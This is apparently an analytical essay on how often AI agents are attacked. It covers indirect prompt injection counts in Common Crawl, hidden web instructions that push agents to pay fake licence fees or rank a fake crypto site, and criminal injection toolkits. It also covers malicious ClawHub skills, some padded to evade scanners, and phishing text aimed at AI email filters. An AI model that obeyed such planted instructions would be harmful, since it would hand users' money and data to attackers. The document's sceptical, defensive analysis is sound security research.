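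In 2026, Google lowered rewards for many individual flaws in Chrome and Android, but it expects its total payments to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. TechRadar reports that the cuts fall on flaws that people can find with AI. Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. Chrome is presumably as valuable to an attacker as it was before, so a falling reward can reflect a larger supply of reports and is weak evidence of the value at stake.

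A reward is more informative when the market sets it. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction, proposed by Ozment, in which the reward starts low and rises until someone reports a flaw. Only the first reporter gets paid, so waiting for a better price is risky. If the reward starts at $1,000 and rises by $100 a day, and the first report arrives after 40 days, the company learns that $5,000 was enough and that smaller sums apparently weren't. An ordinary bounty that nobody claims is harder to interpret. The product may be secure, few people may have looked for flaws, or someone may have found one and sold it to another buyer.

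Comparing rewards that one company offers at the same time rules out its wealth as an explanation for the differences. Google will pay up to $1.5 million for a way to take over the security chip in its Pixel phones without the owner doing anything if the attacker's access persists, and up to half as much if it doesn't. The extra work of making access persist could explain that difference. For Google's AI programme, Particle News lists top basic rewards of $20,000 for making an assistant take harmful actions, $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and $5,000 for using the assistant to help with phishing. It isn't obvious that making an assistant take harmful actions is four times as hard as getting it to help with phishing, so these rewards probably reflect how much damage Google thinks each attack could do.

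## How often are AI agents attacked, and by whom?

Attackers can target AI agents by planting instructions on public web pages, where researchers can also find them. This makes indirect prompt injection on public pages easier to count than most attacks on AI systems. Attempted jailbreaks are mostly in developers' private logs, and malicious emails are in private inboxes. But a planted instruction is only an attempt, because it has no effect unless an agent visits the page and obeys it. Even then, the user may lose nothing.

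### Eight pages in a million

The fullest figures come from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a free collection of copied web pages. Their sample contained 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and got 27,860 matches. Two reviewers removed tutorials, news stories and other harmless text, judging near-identical matches as a group. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

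Only 285 hosts, about 1 in 87,000, had any injections. Counting pages can make injections look much more widespread than counting hosts, because an owner who adds a line to a site's layout adds it to every page. One injection, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Because they retrieved only matching results, these cases are useful as examples but can't be used to estimate how common injections are. Of the 15,387 injections in the combined set, 95% follow one of 54 templates. The most common template is an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. Another appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, so a single piece of software or a widely copied setting may account for half the websites in the study.

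Agents probably encounter injections less often than the average of 8 in a million implies, because people tend to send them to well-known sites. Injections were least common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on domains ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Job boards, shops and web hosting companies had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites. These are places where strangers post content or a recommendation is worth money.

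### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only the phrases on its list. It can miss injections in other languages, in images or in disguised characters, and text that steers an agent without an obvious command. Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login, and a website can show its injected instructions only to AI agents while sending ordinary crawlers a clean copy. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound and don't know how many injections they missed.

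The injections that the search missed probably differ from those it found. Filters also look for the best-known phrase, so a thief has good reason to avoid it, while a prankster can copy it. The search may therefore miss a larger share of dangerous injections than of pranks. The choice of phrases also affects the results. In the study, 99% of injections try to replace the agent's task with another, but the search looked for phrases that do this.

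Some instructions planted for AI agents are not attacks, so a lower bound on planted instructions is also not a lower bound on attacks. For example, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, is a public web page that opens by telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. This instruction is meant to protect the agents.

### Mostly website owners

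Website owners placed about 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that customers post on someone else's site, such as job adverts and product listings, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts. The researchers inferred the purpose of each injection in the combined set from its wording. Some injections have more than one purpose, so they appear in more than one row.

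| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

The study has no category for stealing money. The nearest equivalents are 13 attempts to extract secrets and 157 injections containing destructive commands, which the table counts as disruption. Khodayari and colleagues class all disruption as offensive, but a website owner who feeds random numbers to a program that copies his articles may see it as self-defence. Most of the instructions target such programs, so the study mainly records a dispute over who may use web content.

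Many of the instructions may never reach a model. About half are in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An assistant that passes only the page's text to its model would leave the headers out.

To test whether the instructions work, the researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text, while commercial closed models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. Some of the injections failed only because the pages were too long for certain models to read. The models had no tools, so the test measures whether an injection can change a summary, not whether it can make an agent send an email or make a payment.

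If an assistant read 10 million randomly chosen pages a day for its users, about 80 would contain an injection that this search could find. At a success rate of 1.6%, one or two of those injections would work each day, and the usual result would be a spoiled summary.

### Is the number growing?

In a study published in April 2026, Google searched several of Common Crawl's monthly archives, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each, for instructions aimed at AI systems. It selected pages by pattern matching, used its Gemini model to judge whether the suspicious text was out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries, search manipulation and efforts to keep AI agents away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. One of the more elaborate attempts at search manipulation seemed to come from an automated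 marketing tool, which suggests that some companies now plant instructions that they didn't write themselves.

Google also found a few injections meant to steal data or destroy files. Most were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Anyone could have copied those methods, so lack of knowledge can't explain why attackers hadn't adopted them.

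Some website owners openly test how AI agents respond to hidden prompts. Monperrus (2026), in *Prompt Injection Experiment*, describes hiding one of three prompts in tiny white text on his own web pages for eleven days in April. Each prompt asked visiting agents to contact a script and give their name. A scan could easily count these pages as attempts to extract information, although their purpose was to learn which agents obey.

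Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of injections that Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. As with HackerOne's 540% rise in prompt injection reports, this means little without the starting count, which Google didn't publish. A single owner could cause a jump of this size by adding an injection to every page of a large site. The archives also vary in size, and Google doesn't mention adjusting for that. Help Net Security's article on these findings, and on similar ones that Forcepoint published the same week, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps, which overstates a rate of eight pages in a million.

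Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93% had contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. They conclude that injections last a long time.

At least 5,672 of the 9,676 pages already had an injection in October 2024, so the number of affected pages in the sample can't have risen by more than 71% over the year. The rise was probably smaller, because other pages probably had injections that their owners removed before October 2025. In January 2026, the researchers revisited injections embedded in the body of web pages and found that 34% had gone, some because a job advert had expired or a form had changed. Whether a 71% rise would be fast depends on how quickly people were adopting agents.

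Malicious injections would triple in a year if they kept growing at the rate Google found, 32% in three months. This is consistent with the slower growth in the older data because Google's figure covers a later period and only malicious injections, a small part of the total.

### Pages that ask for money

Security companies that examine suspicious websites have found the clearest attempts at crime. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it so that it could reach its intended victims, human shoppers. Unit 42 calls this the first known case of its kind, and says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer.

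Its March 2026 report describes twelve more cases. In four, attackers try to make an agent spend its user's money by buying a subscription, making a donation, ordering running shoes or sending $5,000 through PayPal. In others, they seek favourable treatment, such as a good review for a spa or a high rating for a job applicant. In one, they tell the AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

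Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using these methods as weapons, but it names no victims. It rates each case's severity by the harm the attack would do if it worked, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database is "critical" even if hardly any visiting agent has a database to delete. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't give the total these percentages are based on. They almost exactly match 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, although larger totals would fit too.

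In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), Zscaler, another security company, linked some of this activity to an organised effort. It found a website posing as documentation for a piece of programming software. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and directed them to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The attacker had filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it.

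The same attacker had ten projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a similar website. The websites claimed to offer services such as restaurant bookings, visa applications and stock images, all plausible errands for an AI agent. One of the ten was the running-shoe site from Unit 42's report, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. That site had looked like an oddity in March but was part of a larger scheme. Building websites for agents to visit took more effort than most of the pranks in Google's scan.

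Zscaler tested the licence page on its own agent with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on four of them, though no real money was involved and Zscaler had set no spending limit. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The wallet's records can't show whether any agent paid, because they wouldn't include card payments. Even a $3 payment could have come from a programmer who fell for the page, since it showed human visitors the same payment options.

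Zscaler's second case was a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, one model accepted the fake when given other web sources as well, and another accepted it when given the fake alone. Some businesses use the same technique to get assistants to recommend their products, but here the user could give a criminal access to their savings. A scan that classifies all such text as search manipulation will therefore group some fraud with fairly harmless content.

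The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on Zscaler's two cases, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), includes an AI-written summary that reports financial losses from the attacks, but Zscaler documented none. A researcher who counted incidents from the database without checking the original report would record a theft that may never have happened.

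### Tools for sale

By late July 2026, criminals were also advertising tools for making prompt injections. *Notes from Underground*, by the email security vendor Proofpoint, describes subscriptions on closed criminal forums starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Most of Proofpoint's examples target assistants that read office workers' mail, and the instructions request things like financial data and spreadsheets.

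The calendar tool has an advantage over ordinary phishing because it may work even if the recipient never opens the invitation. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may read the hidden text when it summarises the day's meetings. The PDF tool looks less reliable, as Proofpoint doubts that an agent would always process the instruction where the seller had placed it. But a file-scanning service did not flag the sample PDF, presumably because it contained only text and no malicious code.

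A buyer who used such a tool to collect $3 licence fees would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. Getting a company to pay one false invoice for $10,000 would cover it for more than five years. Cheap tools are therefore most useful against agents that can reach a lot of money or valuable documents. They also spread the fixed cost of developing an attack over many buyers, as commercial Mac malware does.

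We don't know how many people have bought these tools or whether the buyers made a profit. A seller earns $150 whether or not the tool works, and buyers on a criminal forum are unlikely to get a refund. Proofpoint has not yet seen attackers use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale. It thinks most criminals have had little reason to change their methods because fooling people still works so well. This assessment is more persuasive than a warning would be because Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks.

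The press coverage added no new cases. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported the findings on 30 July, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same research two weeks later. Someone following the threat through the news could mistake one company's observations for a summer-long trend.

### Getting past the spam filter

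Most injections in criminal email seem intended to get the message past AI security tools rather than to control someone's assistant. Scholten and Filar (2026), who work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection, report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections their company sees are meant to make an AI security tool judge a message harmless. The attacker still expects a person to click the link or type in a password.

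Attempts to trick AI email scanners with hidden text go back at least to September 2025. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email posing as a Booking.com invoice, with hidden instructions for language models to classify it as benign. A researcher told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" different emails with text hidden from AI filters in one week, but hadn't seen the trick work.

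Some of these messages contain no instructions. Sublime Security found phishing emails padded with hidden text from a genuine newsletter, which the attacker apparently hoped would make the message look innocent. In Sublime's example the padding failed, because the message was still recognizable as phishing from its link, urgent tone and unfamiliar sender. Spammers padded messages with harmless words long before language models existed. Whether such padding counts as prompt injection depends on the definition, and a company that counts it will report many more attacks on AI than one that doesn't.

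Adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort, so these injections could become very common even if they rarely succeed. Their number depends more on how many email systems use AI filters than on how many people have AI agents.

In October 2026, Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that had added prompt injection aimed at AI agents that handle email. In ordinary invoice fraud, a criminal sends a company a false bill and hopes that an employee will pay it. Adding instructions for an AI agent gives the same email a second way to succeed if the company lets software sort or approve its bills. If the company pays, it may be hard to tell whether the criminal fooled the agent, the employee or both.

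### Has anyone lost money?

In December 2025, Willison noted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. By May 2026 there were only "a handful" of known victims, according to Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026). Neither Unit 42 nor Zscaler identifies a user whose agent paid an attacker, and Proofpoint's evidence is about tools rather than victims.

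All of these companies sell security products, so they profit when customers worry about attacks on AI, and they choose which cases to publish. Their use of words like "weaponized" and of percentages without totals therefore calls for caution. Their more reassuring statements are easier to believe, since Darktrace, for example, has nothing to gain from understating the number of victims.

Criminals can also make money from AI systems without prompt injection. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers take over exposed AI models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Criminals also tamper with tools that people install. According to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.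 Like the attacks on Langflow and LiteLLM, these methods resemble conventional computer crime, for which attackers already have the skills and the buyers. An organisation that recorded only prompt injections would miss these attacks.

The small number of known victims is better evidence that few agents have been used to steal money than that few have been used to steal data. A $5,000 theft appears on a bank statement, where the owner will probably notice it, though a $3 licence fee might go unnoticed. If an agent sends a copy of a spreadsheet to a stranger, the company might never discover the theft, because the original stays in place. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint examined also contained a command to delete the instructions once the agent had uploaded the data. A company that did discover such a theft might have little reason to tell anyone.

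## Do attacks rise with an AI product's users and the money it controls?

Google reported a 32% rise in malicious web instructions over three months. If use of AI agents had grown by 50% over the same months, attacks per unit of use would have fallen by 12% (1.32/1.50 = 0.88). The 50% is hypothetical, but real growth can be much faster. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, reached 98 times their January level by August. If attacks through those tools had tripled over the same period, attacks per call would have fallen by 97%.

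A falling rate per user wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which only requires attempts to rise as use rises. We can write the relationship as

attacks = k × users^b

where k is a constant and b measures how strongly attacks respond to use. If b is 1, doubling the users doubles the attacks. If b is 0, the number of users makes no difference. A 32% rise in attacks with a 50% rise in use gives b = log(1.32)/log(1.50), or about 0.68, so attacks would be growing with use, but less than in proportion.

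The number of attacks per user also doesn't measure each user's risk, because one planted page or poisoned add-on can reach every user. If a marketplace grows from 100 malicious add-ons and 100,000 users to 132 malicious add-ons and 150,000 users, attacks per user fall by 12%, but every user is exposed to 32 more malicious add-ons. Each user's risk depends on how often the add-ons they install are malicious.

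### What a fair test needs

A fair test would count attempted attacks by the date they occurred, which may be long before anyone noticed them. It would also record the product's active users, permissions and the value at stake on those dates, search for attacks with the same tools and effort throughout, and include a comparison product.

Suppose an email assistant gets a payment card, and attempted attacks on it rise from 100 a month to 300, while attempts on a similar assistant without a card rise from 100 to 180. Publicity about assistants or cheaper attack tools could explain the shared 80% rise. The card's own effect is then 300/180, or about 67% more attempts. A single pair could still mislead, for instance if the first company advertised its card heavily, so researchers would want many pairs.

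Companies keep most of these figures private, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the histories of individual products. Two of the best-documented histories are very different from each other.

| | OpenClaw | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 24 November 2025 | November 2024 |
| Early research demonstration | 25 January 2026 | 1 April 2025 |
| First known malicious use | 27 January 2026 | 17 September 2025 |
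| Time from release to malicious use | 64 days | About 10 months |
| Confirmed loss | No named victim | No named victim |

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version under another name, and it went viral in late January 2026. By 2 March, it had 247,000 GitHub stars. Users extend it with "skills", which are files of instructions, sometimes with scripts. They get many skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

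MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, dates four research demonstrations to the ten days starting 25 January. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and used them to reach stored passwords. A day later, researchers showed that a poisoned skill could run any code on a user's machine.

The first known malicious skill appeared on ClawHub the day after that, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency. Its documentation said the bot needed an extra "AuthTool", which was malware that steals passwords, exchange keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker needed someone to follow the installation instructions but didn't need to fool the model.

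Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports at least 14 malicious skills in the first wave, from 27 to 29 January, while OpenSourceMalware's updated count is 28. OpenSourceMalware found a second wave of 386 by 2 February, although its breakdown by publisher suggests that this count may include some of the first wave. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

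The number of skills is a poor measure of the number of attackers. One account published 28 copies of the same automatic updater under slightly different names. All the skills in OpenSourceMalware's report used the same control server, so a single group may have been behind them. One group running a script could produce a rise from 28 skills to more than a thousand in about a week.

The harm is also uncertain. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account but names no victims. Download counts are a poor measure of harm because they can be faked. The researchers who built the poisoned skill pushed its count above 4,000 in an hour by exploiting flaws in the marketplace, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* says the criminals inflated their counts too.

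### Popularity, defaults or distribution?

There were no known attacks on OpenClaw in its first two months, but criminals began targeting it within days of its becoming famous. That timing suggests popularity mattered more than age. However, ClawHub, which gave criminals an easy route to users, was probably only weeks old then, so it opened at about the same time as the publicity began.

*ASTELD* (2026), a study that classifies AI agents, notes that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. Each attempt took almost no effort, so attackers had no reason to stop at one. This ease explains the number of malicious skills better than OpenClaw's popularity does, since a few accounts could publish hundreds each even if OpenClaw gained no users.

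OpenClaw's defaults also helped attackers. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), OpenClaw comes with ClawHub already enabled, and users can install a skill by asking for it in ordinary language. When the request is ambiguous, the agent installs the top search result, which gives attackers a reason to inflate their rankings. Two related agents, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, use the same marketplace, but their users must install the connection to it separately. Comparing infections per user across the three agents would nearly isolate the effect of the default, because all their users face the same malicious skills.

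The attackers wanted cryptocurrency wallets, but they targeted a much wider group than traders. Many of the skills were aimed at traders, and someone who installs a trading bot probably has a wallet worth stealing. However, the largest family in OpenSourceMalware's partial list, with more than 60 copies, posed as YouTube tools. More than 30 copies posed as ClawHub itself, and these had the most downloads.

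### ClawHub after the first wave

The share of malicious skills on ClawHub seems to have fallen steeply as the marketplace grew, which suggests that attacks did not grow as fast as the marketplace. *ASTELD* gives the early counts by the security companies Koi and Bitdefender, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) gives the later one.

| Scan | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
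| Koi, about 1 February 2026 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, February 2026 | More than 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 627 | 66,157 | 0.9% |

Between the first and last scans, the number of skills examined rose 23-fold, while the number of malicious ones less than doubled. At Koi's rate of 12%, the April scan would have found about 7,900 malicious skills.

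The scans used different methods, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Unit 42, for instance, cites a Bitdefender estimate of 17%. Each scan also counts only the malicious skills available at the time, and that number depends on removals as well as attempted uploads. After the February reports, ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner and VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs. Attackers may have lost interest, or they may have kept uploading while ClawHub blocked more of their skills. ClawHub's records of blocked uploads might show which happened.

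Some attackers adapted. Unit 42 found five malicious skills that had escaped blocking between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, apparently because many scanners skip very large files. Two others posed as assistants for traders and reused the fake installation step from January, but with a new server and new malware. This is some evidence for the hypothesis's last stage, in which attackers respond to each defence, although most of the response took little effort. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub used the same trick of a fake prerequisite.

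The remaining two skills in Unit 42's report were designed to make money in other ways. One posed as a financial adviser and steered every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency for the launch of a new coin, so the operator could buy first at the lowest price and sell to outsiders later. Both depend on agents that can influence or spend money, so they fit the idea that new permissions attract new attacks. But they are only two skills among tens of thousands, so any trend is very small.

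### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common way to connect AI applications to other systems. For example, a developer can write an "MCP server" that sends email, and any assistant that supports MCP can use it.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) described tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The first known malicious MCP server appeared five and a half months later and used a much simpler attack. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reported that a developer uploaded a copy of the email company Postmark's server to npm, a public code library. Two days later, he added one line that sent him a blind copy of every email. The package had 1,643 downloads before he deleted it.

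Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports an estimate by Koi, which discovered the package, that it stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which it treated as 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. None of these organisations is named. The download count may also overstate how many there were, because one company can download a package many times and automated systems download packages that nobody uses.

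MCP was already popular by then. Jones's *MCP is Growing Up* puts monthly downloads of its developer kits at 22 million in April 2025, 45 million in July, 68 million in November and 97 million in March 2026. But Soria Parra's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) and Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* both give more than 97 million by 9 December 2025, about three months earlier. A researcher dividing attacks by downloads could therefore get quite different trends depending on which figures they used.

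The number of servers is also unclear. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports more than 21,000 instances detectable on the public internet, but its researchers confirmed only 640 as production servers. More than 40% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Of the 414 servers the researchers tested, 92% lacked OAuth, a standard way of controlling who may connect. If popularity and weak defences were enough to attract attacks, MCP should have drawn a wave of them at least as quickly as OpenClaw did.

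Ease of publishing doesn't explain the difference, since npm also let a stranger publish a convincing copy. The scattering of MCP servers may be part of the reason. *Exposed by Design* had to search eleven sources to find them, whereas OpenClaw's users could all reach the same marketplace with a one-sentence request. The payoff also differed. Malware on an OpenClaw user's computer could take a cryptocurrency wallet, while an attacker with thousands of business emails still has to find something in them to sell. Earlier malicious servers may also have gone unnoticed.

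### Stolen access to models

Some thieves want to use an AI model rather than control someone's assistant, so they steal the keys that customers use to run the model. The attacker in the LiteLLM case searched for such keys in April 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the malware on ClawHub had collected them two months earlier. Neither case has a confirmed loss, although a victim would probably notice one on the next bill.

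The ClawHub malware took browser passwords, wallets and server keys as well as keys for AI models, as this kind of malware usually does. Collecting one more type of key takes almost no extra effort, even if the thief has no plan for it, so the theft doesn't show that attackers particularly wanted access to models.

Theft of access should grow with the number of keys that customers store carelessly and with how much can be spent with each key. Making a model much harder to fool does not protect these keys. The model's age hardly matters, because a key is worth stealing as soon as its owner adds a way to pay. A growing developer may therefore see more thefts of access even if nobody becomes more interested in attacking its models.

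### A cost of $0.0027

We can only guess what an attacker stood to gain in most of these cases. We have figures for both cost and value for ERC-8004, the public registry in which agents list themselves and clients rate them. Xiong and colleagues estimate that pushing an agent's average rating across a threshold of 90 out of 100 costs a median of $0.0027 on Base, one of the registry's three blockchains. They compare this with the total payments that agents' wallets had received, a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74. The median payment total is 259 times the median cost.

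The attack is cheap because the registry takes a plain average. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, the number of perfect ratings needed to lift the average to a threshold τ is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

rounded up. With four ratings averaging 85, an attacker needs two more to reach 90. The typical agent has so few ratings that one is enough. Lowering a score is easier still, since the registry accepts ratings far outside the usual scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

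The $0.70 is money that an agent had already received, so the factor of 259 isn't a rate of profit. A false rating can at best divert some of what clients pay in future, but a gain of 0.4% of the $0.70 would cover the cost.

Xiong and colleagues observed apparent manipulation as well as the opportunity for it, but didn't measure whether anyone lost money. Much of the activity doesn't look like an effort to win customers. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and by only 0.2 on Base. Xiong and colleagues think many of the patterns fit automated seeding of reputations.

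The study's figures also allow a rough comparison between the blockchains. The last three rows below are estimates based on its percentages. "Working agents" are those with a valid listing and a service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Working agents | 1,000 | 3,600 | 7,600 |
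| Flagged reviews | 1,300 | 28,000 | 114,000 |
| Flagged reviews per working agent | 1 | 8 | 15 |

Suspicious reviews rise faster than working agents, so b would be above 1. But reviews also get cheaper from left to right, and three blockchains are too few to tell whether size or price matters more. A test of value would compare agents on the same blockchain, where reviews cost about the same, to see whether those that earn more attract more false ratings.

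### Where funds and thefts are both public

Decentralised finance could offer a better test. It consists of lending and trading programs that run on public blockchains without a bank. Anyone can look up how much money a program holds, and large thefts are usually visible too. Researchers could check whether, among programs of the same age on the same blockchain, those holding more money are attacked more often.

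To test whether thieves target programs that hold more money, a study would have to count attacks rather than add up losses. Suppose thieves pick programs at random, succeed against 1% of them each year and take everything those programs hold. Programs holding $100 million would lose an average of $1 million a year, and programs holding $1 million would lose an average of $10,000. The average loss would be a hundred times higher in the richer group even though the thieves ignored value. Price changes cause a similar problem, because if a coin doubles in price, the funds held and the sums stolen both double in dollars without any change in the thieves' behaviour.

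Even a clear result might not carry over to an AI assistant with a payment card, since banks can reverse card payments but not cryptocurrency transfers. Attacks on such an assistant would probably rise less with the amount of money it can reach.

### Would we have noticed anyway?

OpenSourceMalware examined skill marketplaces after OpenClaw became famous and found its first malicious skill within minutes. An obscure marketplace might have had the same problem without anyone looking. This uneven scrutiny affects the count of attacks more than their timing, because publication dates show when a skill appeared even if nobody examined it until later. Attacks could still have started earlier than those dates show if some malicious skills disappeared before anyone looked.

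The number of malicious skills found can depend heavily on how much effort researchers put in. The *Technical Report* (2026) on threats in agent skills confirmed only 76 in an old copy of ClawHub, because its researchers didn't have time to review everything their software had flagged. Automated scanners can't settle the count alone, because they often disagree. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared three scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, or 39%, but all three flagged only 446.

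Most of those flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". A scanner based on a language model flagged nearly five times as many skills as VirusTotal did, so switching from VirusTotal to that scanner could make attacks on ClawHub appear to rise nearly fivefold. Xiong and Zhang also had people review a sample of 180 skills. The scanners flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention.

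A drop in the effort needed to attack is a less convincing explanation for the wave on OpenClaw. In the same month, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills for *Do Not Mention This to the User* from two other registries, which developers use for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%, and one actor was responsible for more than half. If attacks had simply become easy everywhere, a much larger share of the skills in these registries should have been malicious. The comparison isn't perfect, because Liu and colleagues confirmed each case by running the skill, a stricter test than some others used, and they may have finished collecting before the largest uploads to ClawHub.

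### Popular products that attackers mostly left alone

OpenClaw is a well-known case because so much went wrong. Even if attackers had ignored ninety-nine other popular products, OpenClaw's history would still show fame followed by attacks. A better approach is to choose products by size and then see what happened to them.

Skills in the registries that Liu and colleagues studied run with the user's full privileges, as OpenClaw's do, and the registries offered far more skills than ClawHub did at the time. Yet the malicious share was about one seventy-fifth of what Koi found on ClawHub. Broad permissions and a large catalogue were evidently not enough to attract attacks on a comparable scale. One difference is that these registries mostly index skills from public GitHub projects, while ClawHub was the built-in shop of a widely discussed agent.

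OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised versions of ChatGPT, was larger again. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 755,297 customised GPTs, which found that 2,051 (0.27%) violated OpenAI's policies. Some of the violations leaked private data, but others involved harmful content and weren't attacks on users. Customised GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so a criminal who publishes one can't use it to search a visitor's hard drive for wallets. Thieves therefore had much less to take from the store's users, even though they could hide among a huge number of products.

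These comparisons fit the second stage of the hypothesis, in which people attack once it becomes worthwhile, better than a steady rise in attacks with the number of users. On ClawHub, an attacker could reach many people at almost no cost and steal something easy to sell. MCP and the GPT Store had plenty of users but lacked at least one of these advantages. The coding registries are harder to explain, because a malicious skill there could steal much the same things from a developer's computer. Perhaps their users chose skills more carefully, or perhaps criminals had not yet targeted them by January.

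## Can weaknesses in AI models be fixed like software bugs?

Developers can fix weaknesses in the code around an AI model like other software bugs, but this is only partly true of weaknesses in the model itself. The software life cycle depends on developers being able to locate a flaw and correct it, so that the exploit stops working on patched machines. Langflow's developers can do this by publishing a patch, and ClawHub can delete a malicious skill once someone finds it.

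### Code and model

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Its code started certain tasks at a click without checking that the user had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This is an ordinary software bug, even though it affects an AI product. Once a developer adds the missing check, forged clicks will fail no matter how many an attacker sends.

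Developers can't add such a check to a language model, because instructions and data reach it through the same channel. Labels can mark where a stranger's email begins, but the labels are also text, and the model has only learned to give them some weight. LiteLLM had a similar problem when it put users' keys directly into a database query. The standard solution for databases is to send the query and the data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable equivalent. A model must interpret an email to summarise it, and in doing so it may follow an instruction in the email.

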